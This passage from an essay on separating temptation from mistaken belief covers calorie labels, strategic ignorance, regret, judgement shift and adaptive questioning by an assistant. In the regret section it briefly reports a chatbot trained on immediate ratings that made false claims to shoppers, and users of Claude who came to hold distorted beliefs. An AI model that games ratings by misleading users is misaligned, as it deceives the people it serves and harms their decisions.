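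Only 32% of customers noticed the labels after the law took effect, up from 17%, and just 6% of all customers said they had used them. The result is therefore weak evidence that people learned the truth and carried on, as we would expect if they were tempted. The study also had no comparison group. Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026) included one in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, made up of purchases in Scotland and Wales from businesses outside the large chains. They found no detectable change in the purchases of a panel of about 7,500 people, but their margin of error runs from a 20% fall to a 12% rise, so they could have missed a drop as large as the one at Starbucks.

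*Calorie labelling and other drivers of takeaway food choices* (Cornelsen, Tanasache and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,040 people in England who order takeaway online, provides the evidence closest to the dinner example. Only 23% had noticed calorie labels on their last order, and 71% of those said the labels had not affected their choice of food. Many may not have cared, since just 22% of those surveyed rated healthiness as important when choosing a takeaway, compared with 56% for a home-cooked meal. This difference may reflect temptation, if people lose interest in health whenever takeaway is on offer, but they may also order takeaway on evenings they have set aside for a treat.

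All these studies concern facts about food. The gym study instead corrected a false belief that members held about themselves. Learning how far they overestimated their own attendance made them more willing to pay for motivation.

### What it is worth to look

Instead of delivering a fact, a researcher can leave it where the person could find it and see whether they look. A consistent person who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects free information to leave them worse off, because they can always do what they would have done without it. If s stands for the possible answers and a for the possible actions, then

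Σ P(s) × maxₐ E[u(a) | s] ≥ maxₐ Σ P(s) × E[u(a) | s] = maxₐ E[u(a)]

On the left, the person picks the best action for each answer. On the right, they must pick one action for all the answers, which can be as good but never better.

Suppose a recipe takes either 20 minutes, at an effort of 4, or 60 minutes, at an effort of 12. The later benefit is 10, so cooking is worth 6 or −2 compared with takeaway. A person with no present bias who thinks the two times equally likely would cook without checking, and expect to gain 2. If they check first, they cook only when the recipe is short. They then expect to gain half of 6, or 3, so the answer is worth 1 to them. Its worth depends on how sure they already are:

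| Chance that the recipe takes 20 minutes | Choice without checking | Expected value without checking | Expected value after checking | Worth of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Order | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 25% | Either | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | Cook | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | Cook | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Checking is worth most when the person is undecided, and little when they feel sure. If finding the recipe takes an effort of 0.5, neither the person in the top row nor the one in the bottom row will look for it. So someone who is confident but wrong has little reason to look, and the fact that they don't search is no evidence that their belief is correct.

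Looking things up also doesn't show that a person is free of temptation. With a β of 0.5 and the two times equally likely, cooking at seven is worth 5 − 8 = −3, so the person orders if they haven't checked. If they learn that the recipe takes 20 minutes, cooking is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and they cook. Judged with β set to 1, checking raises the value of the evening from 0 to 3, a larger gain than the consistent person's. A tempted person who understands this has good reason to look the recipe up at breakfast, but they may put that off too, since looking takes effort now and the benefit comes later.

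It would be surprising for someone to turn down a free answer that might change their choice. But the argument that free information cannot hurt holds only if nobody else acts on it. If a housemate who hears that the recipe is short will insist on a home-cooked dinner, the person may prefer that neither of them knows. Someone with present bias can have a similar reason to avoid information, because their later self may act on it in a way they don't want now.

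### Choosing not to know

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) consider a person who can learn for free how much a pleasure will harm them later. They show that this person may stop learning before they know the answer if their preferences are time-inconsistent and they cannot bind their later selves.

Suppose, for example, that the person doesn't know how badly salty takeaway affects their blood pressure, and a free test would tell them. Cooking still takes 6 units of effort. Its later benefit is 8 units if takeaway does them little harm and 18 if it does a lot, and both are equally likely. The person's β is 0.5.

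| What the person knows | Later benefit of cooking | Value of cooking at seven | Choice | Value of the evening with β set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 13 on average | 0.5 | Cook | 7 |
| Takeaway does little harm | 8 | −2 | Order | 0 |
| Takeaway does a lot of harm | 18 | 3 | Cook | 12 |

Without the test, fear of the worse result is just enough to make the person cook. If they take the test and get good news, they order instead, although cooking would still have been worth 2 when judged in advance. The test therefore lowers the evening's average value from 7 to 6, so at breakfast the person should refuse it. A consistent person would cook whatever the result and would not mind taking the test.

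At seven the person would like to know the result after all, because the test raises the value of that evening, as they then see it, from 0.5 to 1.5. But they would still know the result on later evenings, which would make each of those worth 1 less. They count each later loss at half, so with more than two such evenings ahead they refuse the test at seven as well. They refuse only if they trust themselves to keep refusing, because if they expect to take the test tomorrow anyway, they may as well take it tonight. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that in their model the person is better off at every date if they can sustain this ignorance than if they learn everything.

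The result depends on the numbers. If the larger benefit were 14 instead of 18, the person would order when ignorant (5.5 − 6 = −0.5) and cook after bad news (7 − 6 = 1). They should then want the test, even though β is the same.

Ignorance can also serve as an excuse. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes a model in which people with present bias avoid learning about future harm so that they can indulge without guilt. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of participants chose to ignore free information about calories. Among participants at risk, this ignorance led to significantly higher calorie consumption, the opposite of what we would expect if people stayed ignorant to discipline themselves. Some of the 58% may not have wanted an excuse, because they would have eaten the same meal whatever the calorie count.

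A simpler explanation, which requires no present bias, is that people may dislike bad news. The person who is 90% sure that the recipe is short gains only 0.2 by checking, so even a slight dread of finding out it is long would stop them. Someone who would cook regardless of the result of the blood pressure test gains nothing from taking it, so any worry about the result is reason enough to decline.

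A researcher therefore learns little from a refusal without also learning how ignorance affects the person's behaviour. The researcher could test this by giving the information to a random half of those who declined it. Those who had stayed ignorant to discipline themselves should then order takeaway more often, while those who had wanted an excuse should order it less often. People who only dislike bad news could order more or less often, depending on the news. The researcher could also offer the calorie count of a meal that the person has already eaten and will never order again. Knowing it cannot weaken their resolve, so if they still refuse, guilt or a dislike of bad news is the more likely reason.

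### Measuring knowledge and self-control together

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), tried to measure mistaken belief and temptation in the same people without changing either. They surveyed American households that scan their groceries for a market research panel. The survey tested nutrition knowledge with a quiz and measured self-control by asking people how accurate it was to say that they drink sugary drinks more often than they should.

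Households that knew less about nutrition or reported less self-control bought more sugary drinks. The researchers use these differences to estimate that the average household would consume 31% to 37% less if it had a dietitian's knowledge of nutrition and no self-control problems. At the lower end of that range, about half of the reduction comes from better knowledge and half from better self-control.

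The share due to knowledge, around a sixth of consumption, is many times the 1.8% reduction that Cochrane found for calorie labels. The two figures are compatible because a dietitian knows far more than one number on a menu. But people who care about their health also tend to learn about nutrition, and they might drink less soda even if they had never read a label. The researchers adjusted for people's reported tastes and concern for health, which helps only as far as those reports are accurate.

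The estimate for self-control depends even more on self-report. The quiz had right answers, and the scanner recorded purchases, although it missed drinks bought in restaurants and from vending machines. The researchers estimated that total consumption was 39% higher than grocery purchases. For self-control, they had only people's opinions of their own drinking. Someone who drinks a lot of soda because they love it may agree that they drink too much just because they know others would think so. Someone who has only recently learned how much sugar a can contains could give the same answer about the past year without ever having felt tempted.

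## Regret and other judgements after the choice

People who say they drink more soda than they should are judging their past choices. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses such judgements to distinguish two kinds of people. A self-indulgent person pursues excessive pleasure by choice, stands by that choice and is unlikely to repent. A person who lacks self-control acts against their own judgement and tends to regret it. Aristotle compares self-indulgence to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and lack of self-control to epilepsy, which comes and goes. He thinks only the person who regrets what they did can be cured.

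Regret distinguishes someone who ordered takeaway against their better judgement from someone who thinks it was the right choice. But someone who ordered it because they misread the recipe may also wish they had cooked, once they learn how quick it would have been.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced regret of this kind with little that could count as temptation. They asked 200 people online to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot to earn good ratings straight after each conversation, which encouraged it to make false claims. Its users rated their satisfaction at 3.74 out of 5 on average just after deciding. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average fell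 to 2.65. Their regret rate, measured by whether they kept or returned the product, was 64%. With a version trained on ratings that took outcomes into account, satisfaction stayed at about 3.7 and the regret rate was 23%.

### What to ask besides regret

Two further questions help to separate temptation from error. One is whether the person knew the relevant facts when they chose. The other is whether, with only that knowledge, they would want to make the same choice again. The word "want" matters, because a tempted person who knows themselves well may expect to order again and still wish they wouldn't. The next morning, people who ordered takeaway would answer as follows:

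| Person | Regrets ordering | Says they knew the facts | Would want the same choice with the same knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted, aware or naive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thought the effort was 12, has since learned it is 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Still thinks the effort is 12, but it is 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train was late | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-indulgent | No | Yes | Yes |

We can identify the tempted person and the person who has discovered a mistake from their answers, but the other three people answer alike. A record of what each of them planned that morning would distinguish the one with the late train, who meant to cook. Telling the other two how much effort cooking really takes would give only the mistaken one a reason for regret.

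A lack of regret is therefore poor evidence that someone made no mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the AI model Claude, describes about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality. Many acted on these beliefs, for example by ending relationships, and most kept believing them rather than expressing regret. In about 50 other cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it immediately. The analysis could detect only regret that users expressed in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later.

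### Memory and luck

Both questions rely on people remembering what they knew. In the earlier example, cooking the recipe is worth 6 if it takes 20 minutes and −2 if it takes 60. At seven, a person with no present bias thinks there is a 20% chance it will take 20 minutes. The expected value of cooking is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so they order.

The next day they learn that the recipe takes 20 minutes. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If this person now remembers giving the shorter time a 50% chance, cooking will seem to have been worth 2 when they decided against it. They will say that they knew better and gave in, although they only made a reasonable guess that turned out wrong.

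Some of the people who sent AI-drafted messages later told the chatbot that they should have listened to their intuition. They may have had real doubts and ignored them, or the doubts may have become clear only after the recipient reacted badly. A tempted person could make the opposite memory error and recall thinking that the recipe would take ages, because a mistake is easier to admit than weakness. In either case, a record of the person's estimate from before the choice would show which happened.

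Regret can also depend on luck. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) note that psychologists distinguish regret about how one decided from regret about how things turned out. Someone who sensibly buys fish for dinner may regret it because the train is late and the fish spoils, while someone who gives in to takeaway may have no regrets because a friend drops by to share it. A researcher should therefore ask whether the decision was good given what the person knew, and compare many evenings so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out.

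### Regret that changes with time

People may judge the same kind of choice differently as the years pass, even with a perfect memory. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue that regret about indulgence fades while regret about missed pleasure grows. In the working-paper version, they asked each of 63 travellers and park visitors to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure, either in the past week or at least five years earlier, and to rate their present feelings from 1 to 7.

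| What the person had chosen | Present feeling | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Pleasure | Guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Work | Regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Work | Missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |

People regretted choosing pleasure barely more than choosing work when the choice was from last week, but they regretted choosing work far more when the choice was older. Keinan and Kivetz explain this by the emotions in the table, since guilt about a single indulgence wears off, while over the years people notice how many pleasures they have passed up.

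They found a similar pattern among 69 students who had just returned from winter break. Some judged that break and others the one a year earlier, using statements such as "I should have studied more" and "I should have traveled more". On a scale from −4 (regretting only a lack of virtue) to +4 (regretting only a lack of fun), the recent break scored −0.5 and the earlier one 0.7. Twenty-four alumni looking back forty years regretted missed fun even more than the students did.

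These studies compare different people and different occasions, so they don't show anyone changing their mind about one choice. The working evenings that people still remember after five years may be unusual ones, such as an evening when they missed a wedding. The students may also have known more a year after the break than a week after it, when they couldn't yet tell whether studying too little would hurt their grades. Some of the change could therefore be a sensible response to new information.

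When people are asked about a choice affects their answer. A person may regret a takeaway the morning after, but five years later regret the evenings when they stayed in to cook while their friends went out. The definition of temptation used here depends on what a person endorses from a distance, and these results suggest that people can make opposite judgements after a day and after five years. A researcher who wants to compare judgements before and after a dinner should ask at similar distances from it, such as a few days ahead and a few days afterwards.

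Asking people about regret can also change what they choose next. Keinan and Kivetz report that thinking about short-term regret leads people to choose work and necessities, whereas thinking about long-term regret leads them to choose leisure and luxury. This holds for real choices too, so a question about regret is not a neutral measurement.

### Regretted time on the phone

Researchers can use phones to ask people about a choice within minutes of their making it. In *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, researchers texted adolescents at various times. Those who were already on their phones rated their current mood as better than their mood before they picked the phone up. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, students said they felt guilty after long sessions because they had wasted their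 time.

Together, these reports of pleasure during the session and guilt after it seem to fit temptation, although they come from different people and the adolescents had to remember their earlier mood. A person can also enjoy a session while thinking that they should stop.

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people through 1,445 social media sessions over a week. When people left an app, they rated their regret and said whether they had spent more or less time than intended. Regret correlated more strongly with the gap between intended and actual time (0.48) than with the length of the session (0.20). People seem to regret departing from an intention more than spending a long time.

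However, participants reported their intention only after the session. Someone who regrets half an hour of scrolling may remember having meant to stay for five minutes, even if they had no limit in mind. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 17 people why they were opening an app as they opened it. At eight in the evening, these people looked at screenshots of each session and rated their regret. When they had opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time. Yet sessions that departed from the original intention caused only slightly more regret than the rest.

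Of the 3,946 app sessions, people most regretted those they had begun with no specific goal. These sessions didn't break a plan, so a search for preference reversals would have missed them. One participant said she was less likely to regret going on Facebook when she meant it as a break than when she was putting off another task. Her regret depended on why she had opened the app as well as on what she did there.

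In interviews, participants in Ahmed and colleagues' study gave reasons that fit both temptation and mistaken belief. Some had used social media to escape an unwanted task, which sounds like temptation. Some had lost track of time, which is a false belief about how long they had been scrolling. Both lead people to spend more time than they intended and to regret it. Neither research team asked people in the middle of a session how long they thought they had been there and whether they wanted to continue. Comparing the first answer with the phone's clock, and the second with the same person's view that evening, would help to separate the explanations.

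### When temptation changes the belief

So far, "knowing at the time" has meant holding a belief that temptation doesn't change. The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that temptation often changes the belief too. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he argues that temptation can overwhelm a person's judgement, so that they order takeaway while thinking they should cook. It can also corrupt their judgement, so that ordering seems best at the time, though it would not have in a cooler moment. This second effect is known as judgement shift. Plato also thought that people's estimates could be distorted, but he attributed this to nearness, while Holton attributes it to the desire itself.

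Suppose a person knows that one takeaway tends to lead to more. In the morning they expect that if they order tonight, they will cook on only 8 of the next 20 evenings. At seven they tell themselves that one evening will not matter, and expect to cook on 16. The following morning they say 8 again. To detect this, a researcher has to record the same belief before, during and after the choice:

| What happens | Morning before | At seven | Morning after |
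|---|---|---|---|
| The person gives in, but their judgement stays the same | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Temptation shifts their judgement | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| A friend offers at six to cook with them all month | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| They are wrong throughout | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The belief has to concern a fact that somebody can check, here by counting dinners. Asking how much cooking is "worth" would not work, because β also lowers that answer at seven without changing any belief. Asking whether the person believes that "one evening will not matter" is also a poor test, because that may be true of each evening taken alone. Holton's smoker reasons similarly that no single cigarette will do much harm.

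A belief that changes and then returns could still have another cause. Tiredness or hunger might make anyone more hopeful or more gloomy at seven, so the researcher should ask the same question on evenings when takeaway isn't available. If the answer still rises to 16, the temptation of takeaway isn't the cause. The researcher should also ask before the person orders, because afterwards they may be defending their decision, and should offer a small payment for an accurate forecast. If the payment brings the answer back to 8, the person probably never believed 16 and was only making an excuse.

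Asking at seven may also influence the choice. Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. He cites experiments by Karniol and Miller in which thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in, because those benefits looked smaller under temptation. This happened only when the rewards for holding out and giving in were roughly comparable. A researcher could ask the question on a random half of evenings and check whether people order more often on those evenings.

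Holton does not call it weakness of will when someone drops a resolution because they have become convinced, even unreasonably, that it rested on a false premise. He makes an exception when the conviction is a rationalisation triggered by the desire that the resolution was meant to defeat. A shifted judgement is therefore both a false belief and a sign of temptation. Correcting it at seven may not help for long, because the same desire can lead to another excuse.

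Holton holds that a resolution can protect a person from such shifts. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can weaken the resolution itself. A person who resolved on Sunday to cook all week may decide at seven on Tuesday that the resolution was silly. Recording the person's opinion of the resolution at all three times would also be useful.

### Whether the later self knows better

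When someone's forecast for the next 20 evenings returns to 8, counting can show which forecast was right, but it can't settle which wish should prevail when an earlier wish returns. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, gives a reason to trust the later judgement, since informed and deliberate evaluations, perhaps including retrospective ones, may be better than immediate ones. It notes that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. It suggests showing users a summary of their past month and asking them, once they have reflected, how well it matches their goals.

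The later self has the advantages of knowing how the evening went, no longer being attracted by the menu, and having time to think. But they also judge after the effort is over and while the benefits are still arriving. Ordering was right on the evening when the train was late. At noon the next day, though, the person has no home-cooked lunch and may easily wish they had cooked, since their tired self of the night before would have done the chopping. They may no longer know how bad the effort would have been, like the runner imagined by Bryan and colleagues, whose pain fades from memory.

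Holton agrees that people should not always stick to an earlier plan. If someone resolves for a trivial reason to go without water for two days, and after one day is far thirstier than they imagined, sticking to the resolution would be mere stubbornness. By then they know how bad the thirst is, which they did not fully appreciate when they made the plan, and which anyone judging the choice later may not fully appreciate either.

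A person's later judgement is therefore more reliable about consequences than about effort. One way to use both judgements is to have the person record the effort while they cook and the benefits the next day, then compare the two figures without giving either day extra weight. If the effort is 6 and the benefits are 10 on ordinary evenings, they have good reason to regret ordering on such an evening. If the effort is 12 and the benefits are 10, they were right to order, however much they miss the lunch.

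## Questions and interventions an assistant could use

An AI assistant with access to a person's calendar, recipes and takeaway orders could ask about dinner in the morning, at seven and again the next day. It could also try small interventions, such as stating the cooking time or offering to block an app. Few people would put up with all of this every evening, so the assistant has to choose, and it can do so with a statistical method called Bayesian experimental design. The assistant gives each explanation of the person's behavior a probability and works out how likely each answer would be if that explanation were true. It then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most relative to the bother it causes.

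### Choosing what to try first

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the explanations have probabilities p, their entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of one third each to aware temptation, unaware temptation and a mistaken belief about the cooking time. The entropy is then 1.58 bits. All the figures in this example are invented.

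At half past six, the assistant could tell the person that tonight's recipe takes 20 minutes. The probability that they then cook instead of ordering is 0.1 for a tempted person, aware or not, and 0.7 for a mistaken person. Alternatively, the assistant could offer in the morning to block the takeaway app that evening. The probability of accepting is 0.6 for an aware tempted person and 0.1 for an unaware tempted person or a mistaken person.

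The overall chance that the message changes the choice is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.3. If the choice does change, the probability of mistaken belief rises to 0.7/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.78. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Result | Chance of this result | Aware temptation | Unaware temptation | Mistaken belief | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message changes the choice | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
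| Message changes nothing | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| Person accepts the block | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.06 |
| Person refuses the block | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.50 |

After the message, the average entropy is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 1.45 = 1.31 bits, so the message provides about 0.27 bits of information. After the offer, it is 0.27 × 1.06 + 0.73 × 1.50 = 1.38 bits, so the offer provides about 0.20 bits. If both would bother the person equally, the assistant should start with the message.

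If the message changes nothing, the probabilities become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and the assistant has to recalculate the gains. A message about a different recipe the next evening would gain 0.16 bits, while offering the block would gain 0.21, so the assistant makes the offer next. If the person accepts it, the probability of aware temptation rises to 0.82. Another recipe message would then gain only 0.06 bits, and the assistant could reasonably stop. If the person refuses, unaware temptation becomes the most likely explanation, at 0.56.

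Inconvenience can reverse the order. If the offer is twice as inconvenient as the message, its gain per unit of inconvenience in the second step is only 0.11, and another recipe message is the better choice. The offer might be that inconvenient if a blocked app would leave the person stuck when their train is late.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives a second way to write the gain, as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the truth. An unpredictable answer may therefore be worthless. The paper's example is a game of 20 Questions in which a player has to identify a famous person. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.01 bits, because the answer would be nearly as hard to guess if one knew who the person was. Asking whether they are European gains 0.80 bits. For the dinner, "Are you hungry?"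 would gain little, since hunger at seven is about as likely under all three explanations.

A large gain isn't always useful either. If the assistant would show the cooking time whatever it learned, finding out whether the person had misjudged it would not improve their evening. The method can use other measures, such as how much the answer would improve the assistant's help.

### When the predicted answers are wrong

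The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities used in it. Many customers in England never noticed the calorie labels on their menus, and people may ignore a message about a recipe in the same way. Suppose the message changes a mistaken person's choice with probability 0.2, not the 0.7 the assistant assumes. Its true gain is then about 0.01 bits, so it was hardly worth sending. If the person's choice stays the same, the probability of mistaken belief should fall only from 0.33 to 0.31, but the assistant lowers it to 0.14. The error grows with more data. After three such messages about three recipes, the assistant puts the probability at 0.02, when it should be 0.26.

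If the message also works as a reminder and leads half of tempted people to cook, a changed choice raises the probability of mistaken belief only to 0.7/1.7 = 0.41. The assistant therefore needs to compare the message with a plain reminder, as described earlier.

Leaving out an explanation misleads the assistant as much as a wrong probability does. The person with the late train ignores the recipe message and sensibly refuses the block. The assistant in the example would conclude that unaware temptation was most likely, with a probability of 0.56, because it cannot represent a good reason for ordering. Its explanations should include the possibility that the person has new information, and it should keep some probability for causes nobody has thought of.

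Choudhury and colleagues use a language model to supply the explanations and probabilities. Their program lists hypotheses that fit the answers so far, proposes questions, estimates the gain of each, asks the best one and records the answer. They found that the models tended to be overconfident about a few hypotheses, and even GPT-4o often suggested hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers. So the program asks for a varied list, removes any hypotheses that contradict the record and gives the rest equal weight. On average, the program raised the success rate in 20 Questions by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to play. It also improved film recommendations.

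Nobody can know for certain why a person ordered takeaway, so the assistant cannot check its conclusions directly, but it can check its predictions. If it expects 30% of people to change their choice after the message and only 13% do, as would happen with the lower probability above, some of its assumptions are wrong, though it won't know which.

### Wording the questions

These wordings would suit the dinner example:

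| What it measures | When to ask | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | In the morning | "Of the next ten evenings when you plan to cook, on how many will you?" |
| Calm preference | A few days ahead | "If the train is on time and the recipe takes 25 minutes, what would you like to happen on Tuesday, whatever you expect to do?" |
| Wish to restrict takeaway | In the morning | "Shall I hide the takeaway app until nine tonight?" |
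| Wish to restrict cooking | On a different morning | "Shall I hide your recipes until nine tonight?" |
| Strength of preference | In the morning and at seven | "Would you rather cook, or order takeaway and get 2 dollars off next month's phone bill?" |
| Belief about the task | At seven, before any message | "How many minutes will this recipe take from start to finish?" |

The first two questions belong together because they show the gap between what the person wants and what they expect. The assistant could vary the 2 dollars until the person hesitates, and would have to give the discount when the person chooses it. It has to ask the belief question before the message, though asking may prompt the person to look at the recipe.

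Suppose someone with aware temptation predicts cooking with probability 0.2, and the other two types of people predict it with probability 0.9. At the start of the example, asking whether the person will cook tonight would gain 0.36 bits, more than either intervention. But people sometimes answer to please, and if half of the aware people say they will cook because it sounds better, the gain falls to 0.14 bits. Asking for a number out of ten may help, since it allows for a few failures. Paying for accuracy creates another problem, because the person could earn the money by making their forecast come true.

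The offer to hide the recipes has the same purpose as the contracts for fewer gym visits, even though it looks silly. Someone who agrees to hide the app on six mornings out of ten and the recipes on five is mostly agreeing to whatever is offered.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering instead of looking up one they already have. People favour a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate. Their preferences also depend on whether a question asks them to choose, rate or price the options. If the person asks to hide the app but puts a low price on cooking, the difference may therefore come from the form of the questions. To find out whether a preference changes between morning and evening, the assistant should ask the question in exactly the same words both times.

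Questions can also change what people do. An assistant could check for this by asking on only a random half of evenings, but it would need nearly 200 evenings to detect a rise from 40% to 60% with the reliability researchers usually want. Combining many users' records would be faster but would reduce their privacy somewhat.

Asking people what they would choose is safer than asking them why. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. Across 750 comparisons, the effort of writing the email best predicted their choices, and urgency did not predict them. Yet participants ranked urgency first among their reasons afterwards. A rule based on their stated reasons predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted every factor equally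 and 61.3% for one based on their choices.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency and effort had average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the rules differ by only a few percentage points. The choices were also hypothetical, as nobody had an email to send. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. So an assistant trying to find out why someone ordered takeaway should ask that evening about that order, and treat general accounts of "why I order" with more caution.

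### Adapting questions about time

Researchers have already automated one set of questions, which measures how steeply people discount delayed rewards. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) asks 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", choosing R and D each time from the answers so far. Because a person cannot wait long between questions, it uses a neural network trained beforehand, which needs less than a tenth of a second. *Step-DAD* (2025) adjusts such a network to the individual partway through the questions, using 1% of the original training effort, and learns more than a fixed list of questions would.

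*TestBED* (2026), a free toolkit for this kind of work, includes a version that starts from a typical hyperbolic discount rate k of about 0.014 per day. In the simplest form of the curve, 100 in 30 days is worth 100/(1 + 0.014 × 30), or about 70 today. A good first question would offer a choice between about 70 today and 100 in 30 days, since a typical person could choose either. A person who takes the 70 is probably less patient than average, so the next offer might be 50. The program also estimates how erratically the person answers, which keeps one odd choice from shifting its estimate of k too much.

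These programs measure a discount rate accurately but don't show what causes it, since doubt about the later payment can produce the same answers as temptation. The questions in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, come closer to isolating present bias. One list offers a choice between a smaller sum now and 6 dollars in a week, and another offers the same choice with both payments delayed. A person who will accept 4.50 now, but would insist on 5.50 when both payments are delayed, scores (5.50 − 4.50)/6 = 0.17. The survey averages three such scores. Doubt that applies to every delayed payment could still produce this score, so the assistant should also use a revision design.

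An assistant could ask people hypothetical questions more easily than it could pay them. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) supports using hypothetical questions for choices about money, with evidence from the laboratory, the field and the internet. The researchers had expected the largest difference to be in present bias (β), because only the paid version offered real money today. The result may not extend to choices about work, since present bias disappeared in Reddinger's experiment when a choice had only a one in ten chance of taking effect.

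The dinner choice is mainly about effort, so the assistant could use cooking time instead of money. It might ask, "Would you rather make a 20-minute dish tonight or a 30-minute dish tomorrow?", then adjust the 30 minutes until the person has no preference. If they would accept up to 25 minutes tomorrow when asked at breakfast, but up to 45 when asked at seven that evening, the effort of cooking tonight has become much harder to face. The assistant should have them cook the dish they choose, at least on some evenings.

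### What engagement can hide

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or restaurants to show people. Most learn from clicks and viewing time, so they run into the identification problem described earlier. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

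In their model, a viewer who has just watched a video still wants another with probability q. Once they have had enough, an impulse may carry them on to the next video anyway, with probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". Each video is worth v while the viewer wants it and nothing afterwards, and takes up time worth W. The average session length T and the average benefit S are

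T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos the viewer wants and the second part the rest. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1 for two feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

A platform that sees only session lengths cannot tell these apart. If it makes the second feed slightly harder to stop watching, with p at 0.8, sessions lengthen to six videos and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the viewer foresees the wasted time and stops visiting, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily until people suddenly quit.

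Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the feeds apart. The platform could ask viewers how long they had wanted to stay. In the second feed, the difference of three videos would give p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75. The platform could also survey satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. Finally, the platform could suggest a break and see who leaves at once, or count how many people choose to add breaks to their own feeds.

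A break also gives viewers information, though. Someone who leaves may have thought that ten minutes had passed when it was forty, and the model doesn't account for such a mistake. The platform could randomly show some viewers a plain break and others a break that states the time elapsed. If many more people leave when they see the time, mistaken belief is part of the problem.

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) combine what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They assume that choices and ratings both depend on an item's lasting value and immediate pull, but that value counts for more in ratings. For example, cooking might have a value of 8 and a pull of 2, and takeaway a value of 3 and a pull of 9. If value makes up 30% of a choice and pull the rest, takeaway scores 7.2 and cooking 3.8. If value makes up 80% of a rating, cooking scores 6.8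 and takeaway 4.2. In tests on simulated users and real film ratings, the researchers' approach did better than systems that relied on choices alone or recommended only the most valuable items.

Much depends on the assumption about ratings. A person can also choose something and rate it badly because it wasn't what they expected, as the customers of the misleading chatbot did. To tell whether a low rating means temptation or disappointment, the assistant would need to know beforehand what the person expected.

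Anwar and colleagues also explain why recommending the best item can fail. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. Similarly, if an assistant suggests a ninety-minute stew at seven in the evening, the person will probably order takeaway, so the assistant does more good by suggesting a less valuable dish that they will actually cook.

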